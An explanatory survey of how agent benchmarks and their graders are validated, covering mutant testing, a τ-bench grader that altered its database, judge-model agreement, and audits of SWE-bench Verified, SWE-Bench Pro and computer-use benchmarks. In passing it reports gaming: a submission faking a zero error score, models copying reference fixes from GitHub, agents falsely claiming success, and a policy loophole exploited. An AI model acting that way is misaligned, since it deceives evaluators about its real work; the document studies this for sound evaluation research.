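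Liu, Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness in their grader for a task to write a fluid flow simulator. The grader relied on a measure of numerical error that the submission itself reported. One submission, a 134-line program, evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of simulating the flow, and set its error measure to zero. It passed completely once the researchers renamed one field in its output. Their rule is that a grader should recompute such numbers from the submitted files.

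A mutant is a copy of a correct solution with one deliberate fault, used to test whether a grader rejects work that is nearly right. Reviewers first have to remove any mutants that behave the same as the original, since the grader should pass those.

La and colleagues made 567 mutants for 72 of the game-programming tasks in GameEngineBench, and the tests rejected 550 of them, or 97%. They call this rate an upper bound because they had also used these mutants to find and repair weak tests. For 13 of the 17 surviving mutants, the tests ran the faulty code but had no check or input that could distinguish it from the original. In one, a timer that should repeatedly create new computer-controlled opponents does so only once. The test checks that the timer is running when the match starts but doesn't wait for a second wave.

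The mutants also show which tests catch which faults. In 67 of them, the fault was in how the server and the players' machines share information. The tests rejected 65 of these, but 51 were rejected only by tests that checked a player's machine as well as the server. Real submissions had the same kind of weakness. Of the 493 that passed every test short of a full game session, 209 failed in the full session. Without the full-session tests, the agents' scores would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher, and some agents would have ranked differently.

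Tests not strengthened this way can be much weaker. *LoLBench* (2026), which gives coding agents long design proposals to implement, describes 1,688 mutants, which are deliberately wrong solutions that each violate part of a proposal. The original tests rejected 61% of them and the improved tests rejected 96%. The comparison probably overstates the improvement a little, because the researchers built the mutants to expose gaps in the original tests.

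Cruder faults can expose a bad grader. *AfterVibe* (2026) compares two graders on 72 tasks where both accept the correct code, so a positive control alone would not have distinguished them. One passed 47% of partial solutions, none of the unchanged projects and 1.4% of solutions to unrelated tasks. The other passed 42% of the partial solutions, 58% of the unchanged projects and 51% of the unrelated solutions. Many of its checks were commands, such as a project build, that succeed on any code that compiles.

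Testing with mutants measures only false acceptance, so a grader that fails everything would look perfect. Mutants also don't necessarily resemble the mistakes that agents make, as La and colleagues acknowledge. Graders need testing against agents that seek shortcuts too, because ordinary mistakes won't reveal every way to pass without doing the work.

Evaluators can also put a deliberate fault in the grader to test whether their known-answer runs would reveal it. *VerifierBench* (2026) does this for 222 tasks, covering 1,410 combinations of task and fault, with faults such as a deleted check or a condition that always accepts. The benchmark includes a task only if its test cases detect every injected fault.

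### A grader that changed the database

A grader can return the right verdict and still damage the evidence. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found a case of this in τ-bench by checking both the grader's verdicts and its effects on the environment.

To pass a τ-bench task, an agent must leave the database in the right state and include any required text in its replies. The grader works out the right state by carrying out the reference solution, and it does so in the same database that it is grading. Chen's five state checks require that:

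1. calling the grader does not change the state it is grading;
2. grading the same finished run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state;
3. the verdict does not depend on the order in which runs are graded;
4. if the grader hits an error partway, it restores the state and reports the error;
5. after the step that ends a session, the environment still holds what the agent left, and the record contains no extra actions.

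Known-answer controls test the grader's verdict. The grader must fail a run that achieves nothing and a run that outputs the required text without making the required changes. It must pass the reference solution and a run that uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer.

Chen tested whether these eight checks would detect a faulty grader by injecting seven classes of defect. The table below lists each class with the check that was indispensable for it, meaning that without that check, at least one version of the defect that was detected would have been missed.

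| Injected defect | Indispensable check |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Do-nothing and claims-only runs |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | State check 4 |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on grading order | State check 3 |
| Always passes | Do-nothing and claims-only runs |
| Ignores the database | Do-nothing and claims-only runs |
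| Requires the exact spelling of an answer | Alternative spelling |

Chen wrote 21 versions of these defects and tried each on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks (which use the same grading code), and a small artificial domain. In six of the 63 combinations, the altered grader behaved the same as the correct one on all of Chen's probes. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on a correct grader.

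The three misses were the same defect on each target, a grader that hides its own errors. State check 4 examines what happens when the grader hits an error, but this grader suppressed the error, so the check found nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Other test suites could easily have the same problem, so a "not applicable" result deserves some suspicion.

The reference solution, the standard positive control, caught no defects that the other checks would have missed. Chen invented all the defects, so we can't infer how often the reference solution would be redundant in practice.

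The real fault belongs to the first class in the table. At the end of a run, τ-bench's grader hashes the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, carries out the reference solution, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. Its verdict is correct, but it never restores the agent's database. This doesn't affect the benchmark's scores, because the benchmark's own runner uses that first verdict and doesn't read the database again.

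Chen's own harness graded each run separately after the session had ended. By then, the database held the reference solution's result, so the grader was in effect comparing the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would get full marks for the database. Chen calls this an integration failure because it combined an unsafe side effect in τ-bench with a second reading in Chen's harness.

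The fault affected an archive of 4,320 runs, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks under various conditions. The models' provider offers neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions, so Chen couldn't reproduce the runs and instead replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and graded the result. The replay appears faithful, since all 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. The 137 runs that had reached the step limit, which the fault could not affect, also kept their original verdicts.

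The archive recorded at least 4,057 of the 4,183 runs that had not reached the limit as leaving the database correct, so this part of the grading barely distinguished one run from another. In the replay, the number of correct databases across all runs fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes.

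| Agent | Success as first recorded | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score before the correction and the third highest after it. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.28 points, well within the margin of error, so the archive did not establish a winner. After the correction, it was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. The two leading Qwen agents' scores are too close to rank one above the other. The fault raised every agent's score and also hid a real difference between the leading agents and the third.

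Two of Chen's checks would have caught the fault immediately: grading a finished run twice, and confirming that the database still holds what the agent left. Neither needs a person, a reference solution or a call to a model. Chen recommends including both in the automatic tests of any harness that grades agents.

The full set of checks is less portable. Chen tried to apply it to AppWorld, an independently written benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, but could not because the positive control needs a known correct final state. AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen could not rebuild it from the recorded calls, so he reports no detection rate for AppWorld. The checks also assume that the grader runs, but it did not for many runs on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents.

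### Validating a judging model

Some results are hard to check with code, such as whether an agent explained a refusal accurately, so evaluators often have a language model judge them. They can test the judge on the same known cases, but people who know the subject usually have to supply the correct verdicts.

Simple percentage agreement with those people can be misleading. If 90 of 100 runs deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

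κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given each side's rate of "pass" verdicts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compares one of its judges, which decides whether a simulated user behaved properly, with a person who labelled 90 of 100 conversations as passes. The judge agreed with the person on 77% of the conversations, but κ was only 0.142. These figures imply that chance would give 73% agreement, and that the judge missed 6 of the 10 bad conversations and wrongly failed 17 of the 90 good ones. Evaluators should report both error counts alongside κ, which combines them into a single number.

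The human annotators also have to agree with each other. On a different question in the same benchmark, whether the agent succeeded, three annotators had an average pairwise κ of 0.78. *DeepSurvey* (2026) tested its judge by substituting it for one human expert on a panel. The panel's multi-rater κ was 0.64 with the judge and 0.66 without it. This suggests the judge agrees with the experts about as well as another expert would, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

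Another automatic grader is a poor substitute for human labels, because low agreement between two graders shows that they measure different things but not which one is wrong. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a judging model and a programmatic check agreed on 75% of 488 airline conversations, with a κ of 0.21. When the researchers altered the agent's instructions so that it always transferred the customer to a human, the judge failed 26% of the conversations that the programmatic check passed, compared with 13% for the unaltered agent. The judge may well have been right, since an unnecessary transfer can leave the database looking correct.

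The examples used to write a judge's instructions can't also provide a fair test of them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for validating a judge that detects lies. Two people labelled 60 dialogues without seeing any judge's answers. The researchers used 30 to develop the instructions and kept the other 30 for a final test. The annotators labelled the test set only after the instructions were fixed. A judge had to reach a κ of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Only two of the candidate models qualified. Thirty dialogues still leave a wide margin of error, but an explicit threshold makes it harder to excuse a bad judge afterwards.

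The mix of examples in the test set also matters. Chen tested a judge that identified runs in which the agent had stopped making progress, using 106 such runs and 106 others. The judge agreed with a mechanical rule on about 98% of each kind. Chen warns that such figures don't apply to a collection with a different mix. If only one run in 40 had stalled, the same error rates would mean that more than four in ten of the runs the judge flagged had not stalled.

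A judge should also give the same answer when asked again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of chatbot answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. Even with its randomness set to zero, it gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the prompts. The overall winner was the same every time, so the instability matters mostly for individual verdicts and close comparisons.

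Consistency does not make a judge accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. But on the same set of questions, the model changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent on repetition, at 0.958, but changed its verdict on 4% of pairs after the swap.

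Finally, a judge can't detect a fault that doesn't change what it is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, injected faults into correct agent runs and asked a judge to find them. Some faults changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Its input was identical for the original correct runs, so it must have flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here. When the same judge saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

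Real failures may be harder to spot than injected ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judges could tell runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident wording and to treat long sequences of calls as a sign of completion, even when none of the calls changed anything. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better, but an evaluator would have to test that on real failures.

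The transcript often doesn't contain the answer anyway. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, notes that the decisive evidence may be in a file, a database record or the result of running a program. It recommends judges that can gather this evidence before they decide. A judge with that access could check the database for the reservation, but it would then need the same test as τ-bench's grader, to confirm that it leaves the database unchanged.

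## Correct code rejected by SWE-bench tests

SWE-bench takes each task's reference solution and tests from the same code change, so running the reference solution almost never exposes a test that is too strict. Auditors had to look for such tests in other ways, and in 2026 they found many in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the two versions whose scores AI companies quoted most.

### From a merged fix to a task

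Developers who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change in a pull request, often with new or edited tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the original SWE-bench turned this history into tasks in 2023. Its creators took resolved issues from 12 Python projects and paired each with the pull request that resolved it. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests, which form two sets:

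- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the code with the merged fix.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on both, so they show whether a patch has broken something else.

A patch must pass every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The merged fix does so by definition, because a test it failed would be in neither set. The old code fails by definition too, as long as there is at least one fail-to-pass test. Running these two controls can still expose a missing package or an unstable test, but the merged fix will pass and the old code will fail even if the tests' requirements are arbitrary.

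*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The issue to fix was a crash in Django's date selector when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The test requires the selector to return exactly the text "0-0-0" for such input, a value not mentioned in the issue. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, which would stop the crash but fail the test. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, developers mostly wrote these tests to confirm that one fix worked, so they had no reason to allow for others.

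In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject correct code. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, looking for overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and tests that failed because of the environment. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

### The February 2026 audit

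By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems, in three groups:

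| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Strict tests that enforce a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests of features the description doesn't request | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI called the tests in the top row "narrow" and those in the second row "wide". It later replaced these confusing names with "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. It is a share of the 138 audited problems, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362, but o3 usually solved those. The engineers found no material fault in the remaining 56 audited problems, so o3's failures on those look fair.

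Pylint-4551 is an example of a task with a strict test. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. Pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The person who reported the issue wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a parameter `a` declared as a string. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the test file imports the function by that name. An agent can make the diagrams correct with a differently named function, or with no new function, but then Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

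In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that nobody asked the agent to do. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions of

*x<sup>n</sup>* ≡ *a* (mod *p*),

meaning that *x<sup>n</sup>* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function misses it. The example is *x*<sup>5</sup> ≡ 289 (mod 17). Since 289 is 17 × 17, both 289 and 0<sup>5</sup> leave a remainder of 0. An agent can fix this by handling that case separately. But the original pull request resolved three issues at once, and its release note adds that the function now supports composite moduli, that is, values of *p* that are not prime. The task description contains only the issue about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

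The task's author could have repaired pylint-4551 by adding the function's name to the description. To repair sympy-18199, the author would have to remove the tests for the other two issues or ask the agent to resolve those issues too, which would make the task larger.

### Unfair tasks that a model passed

GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one that OpenAI describes, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and Django did add it in version 4.1. The information about the fix apparently came from Django's release notes, which were in the model's training data.

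OpenAI then tested more broadly how much models remembered about the benchmark. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce the merged fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the merged fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases of recall for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

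This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weaker evidence that memory explains all 31 passes, since OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent can also satisfy an unstated requirement by guessing it or inferring it from the surrounding code. Memory seems the most likely explanation when the requirement is an arbitrary name, and less likely when the project has a clear convention.

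Even a few remembered fixes make it harder to tell which tasks are broken. A pass by one agent normally shows that a task can be solved. But an agent that remembers the merged fix has the same private knowledge as the task's author, so its pass is no more informative than the reference solution's. Strict tests can also distort comparisons between models by favoring those that remember more of a project's history.

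AI companies knew about this risk but kept reporting scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, found footnotes about possible memorisation beside the scores in the announcements of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive to stop using the benchmark, since contamination can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI's evidence also covers its own models, so the possible motive is a weak reason to doubt the findings.

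### Strict tests across the whole benchmark

Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 tended to fail, its figures don't show how common strict tests are overall. Aggarwal and Hu estimated this with two judging models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each model a task's description and tests, but not the merged fix. They asked it to imagine competent developers each writing a correct fix from the description alone, and to decide whether all of those fixes would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail.

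Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on 206 tasks whose status they already knew from earlier human reviews and agents' results. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and 4% of those without. These were clear cases, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline ones. Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%). Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so the false alarm rate for Pro is unknown.

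The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the unflagged ones. Strict tests would produce this gap, but so would judges that flagged tasks for being hard. To tell these explanations apart, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests where they required something the task description had not specified. The loosened tests still had to reject the old code and accept both the merged fix and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

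Weaker tests will pass more patches even if the original tests were fair. To control for this, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong for the same reason.

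In a stricter comparison, the model received the same instructions for both groups of tasks, was not shown the judges' findings and could leave the tests unchanged. It left them unchanged for every unflagged task, so none of those patches passed, compared with 49% on the flagged tasks. This difference is weaker evidence because the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges and may just have repeated its earlier judgment.

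If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound. Unlike OpenAI's audit, though, the experiment provides actual agent-written patches that seem to have failed only because of an unstated detail.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced this benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks, 731 of them public, in *SWE-Bench Pro*, and tried to prevent unstated requirements. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts rewrote the available information about each change as a problem statement and a list of requirements and, where necessary, described the interface, such as the names of new functions. People also checked whether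 the tests were relevant and gave stable results. Deng and colleagues described every task as human-verified, with enough context to be solvable.

A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), disputed OpenAI's recommendation a day after OpenAI made it. The post reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, which mostly found lenient tests but also found one that requires a wrong answer. A developer on the flipt project had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had taken its tests from the earlier change. An agent that implements the operator correctly fails, while the reference solution passes because it contains the same mistake as the test.

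A commenter on the post reported auditing the whole public set and finding that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or strict tests. The commenter had raised this in the benchmark's repository and received no reply.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, published another audit in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a judging model decide whether each patch solved the problem.

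| Benchmark | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Datacurve stood to benefit from this result, the judging model decided which solutions were "correct", and 30 tasks is a small sample. Still, the finding that Pro's tests often reject correct work fits the other audits. *TestJack* (2026) counts 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified, based on unstated requirements that most passing runs ignored. DeepSWE's official tests evidently didn't enforce those requirements, so the count doesn't contradict DeepSWE's low rate of false rejections.

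### Two reviews of the same tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered those 286.

In one review, agents based on OpenAI's coding product Codex investigated each task. They could open the project's files, run the tests and study how models had failed. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken in this review, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

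In the other review, five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis or the transcripts. OpenAI escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

So the engineers were harsher than the agents. They also tended to find several faults in a task where the agents found one. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories that the agents had assigned.

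OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative. This is plausible, but the engineers may also have called some tasks underspecified that a thorough developer could have worked out. An agent that explores the project can discover that a seemingly missing detail follows from a convention in nearby code, and OpenAI gave the agents access to the code partly for this reason. Missed conventions wouldn't explain the difference over low-coverage tests, though, where the engineers probably noticed more.

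OpenAI writes that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, yet 37 of the 286 are missing from the engineers' total of 249. OpenAI may be referring only to the 200 tasks that the agents had judged broken. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI didn't publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, as Ganhotra points out. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose such results, any hidden requirements, and a separate score on the cleaner tasks.

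OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The 30% includes tasks whose only flaw is that incomplete work can pass, so it does not measure how many tasks are unfairly hard. The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

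### What the benchmark's makers repaired

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the public set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding another 89, far more than OpenAI had called broken. It counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
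| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total of 480 isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 200 or 249. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was in the grading files, often just to make a script run fewer irrelevant tests. Not all of these changes would have altered a verdict. The rows for unstated requirements and contradictions, which together contain 156 tasks (21% of the benchmark), are closer to what OpenAI was looking for.

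Dan and colleagues used language models to find suspicious tasks and had 23 engineers check them. In the last automatic audit, the models flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected 45 of the flags. Language models evidently help find faults, but an evaluator who accepted every flag would have changed or removed many sound tasks.

If the tests required a behaviour that the instruction omitted, the engineers added it to the instruction rather than rewriting the tests to match, and they didn't describe how the reference solution implemented it. They discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. For each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited instruction. This solution had to pass the hidden tests, and it is a much better positive control than the merged fix.

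One repaired task asked the agent to make vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems, list the applications installed on a Mac. When the name of an application in a folder called Sample.app can't be read, the test expects "Sample". The original instruction asked the agent to keep names exactly as the system returned them, and agents reported "Sample.app". No configuration passed this version of the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they compared passed. The earlier failures were therefore very little evidence about whether the models could write the scanner.

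On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and every task was solved by at least one of the eleven systems tested. The makers had cut off agents' internet access after an earlier round in which one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still remember a fix, and the fixes were public before the models were trained. The high scores therefore don't prove that each model could have worked out every solution itself, but they do suggest that few of the strong models' failures on the original version reflected a lasting limit of their ability.

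### Tests that accept incomplete fixes

Tests taken from a pull request can also be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. An issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test has missing values in both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it would fail whenever only *x* was missing a value.

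The researchers used a language model to write additional tests and fixed the software that reads test results from the logs. They identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as correct, 169 on Verified and 176 on Lite, a smaller subset of the original SWE-bench. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and changed 11 ranks.

Other estimates vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual study of 251 patches from one agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three agents, in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Running more of a project's existing tests would help, but *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that a patch can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional,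 faulty changes to the program's behaviour.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest correction in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write mutants of the merged fix that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed from the top 30 submissions on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

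Some of those rejections are debatable. One issue asked Django's developers to change how one program passes a database password to another. The new test uses a number as the password and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to text. The merged fix does convert it, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords. Whether the patches are wrong depends on how much a careful developer should anticipate, and reviewers of strict tests disagree about that too.

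Yu and colleagues found the same problem when they inspected their own new tests for all 500 tasks. Fifty-three sets of tests contained details copied from the merged fix and could have rejected correct alternatives. The team corrected these sets before reporting the final scores.

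## Wrong verdicts in web, desktop and research tasks

A coding benchmark can run and test the code an agent wrote. Benchmarks of web browsing, office work or research usually compare the result with something the task's author wrote in advance, so valid work fails if it takes a form the author didn't foresee.

### Grading without unit tests

If a task ends in a short answer, the grader usually compares it with a reference string. AssistantBench, which has agents look things up on the open web, works this way. Some graders require an exact match, while others only require the answer to contain the reference. Either kind can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

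If a task changes something on a website, the grader can check the final page or the records behind it. WebArena hosts its own shop, forum and other sites, and checks the address and content of the agent's final page. Anthropic explains that WebArena also checks the site's records when a task should change data. WorkArena's graders read particular fields in ServiceNow, software that companies use for internal administration.

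These checks can reject an outcome the author didn't anticipate. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the expected one. The grader may not have been wrong, though, since an airline might not want its agents to use loopholes.

OSWorld's scripts inspect the whole machine after the agent stops, including its files, application settings and databases. A script that looks for a change in one place can miss an equally valid change elsewhere.

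A person or a model grades open-ended work, such as a research report, against a rubric, a list of criteria written by an expert. Many different results can satisfy a rubric, but good work still fails if a criterion requires something that wasn't in the instruction or if the grader misreads the work.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often such graders wrongly fail agents that operate websites and desktops. They took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, sampling within each benchmark to cover different agents or applications. Each run included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

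Two judging models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run as a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear, and labelled the cause of each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. When the groups agreed, their label became final, and when they differed, a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

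Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen (10.7%) were false rejections, and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
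| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena's grading errors came from how it matched answers. In one task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader marked the answer wrong.

AssistantBench's errors came from the live web. One agent was looking for a restaurant when DuckDuckGo returned an error. It then tried Google and got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block programs. The failure is poor evidence about whether the model could have found a suitable restaurant. But a customer's agent would get the same CAPTCHA, so the score of 0 fairly records what the complete agent could do on the web that day.

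One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The directory where Linux lists power supplies was empty, so no agent could have read the figure. Running a reference solution on the released machine would have exposed this. In OSWorld's eight false rejections, agents reached a valid result by a method that the grading scripts didn't cover.

The audit may have found no grader errors in WorkArena because of the kind of tasks it contains. If an instruction specifies a record and the values to enter, there are few other correct outcomes for a grader to miss. Some failures were also plainly fair, such as when an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". But finding no errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's 5 errors in 23 runs are compatible with a rate of about 10%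 to 42%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small for reliable rates by benchmark. They also sampled only recorded failures, so the audit can't measure false acceptances.

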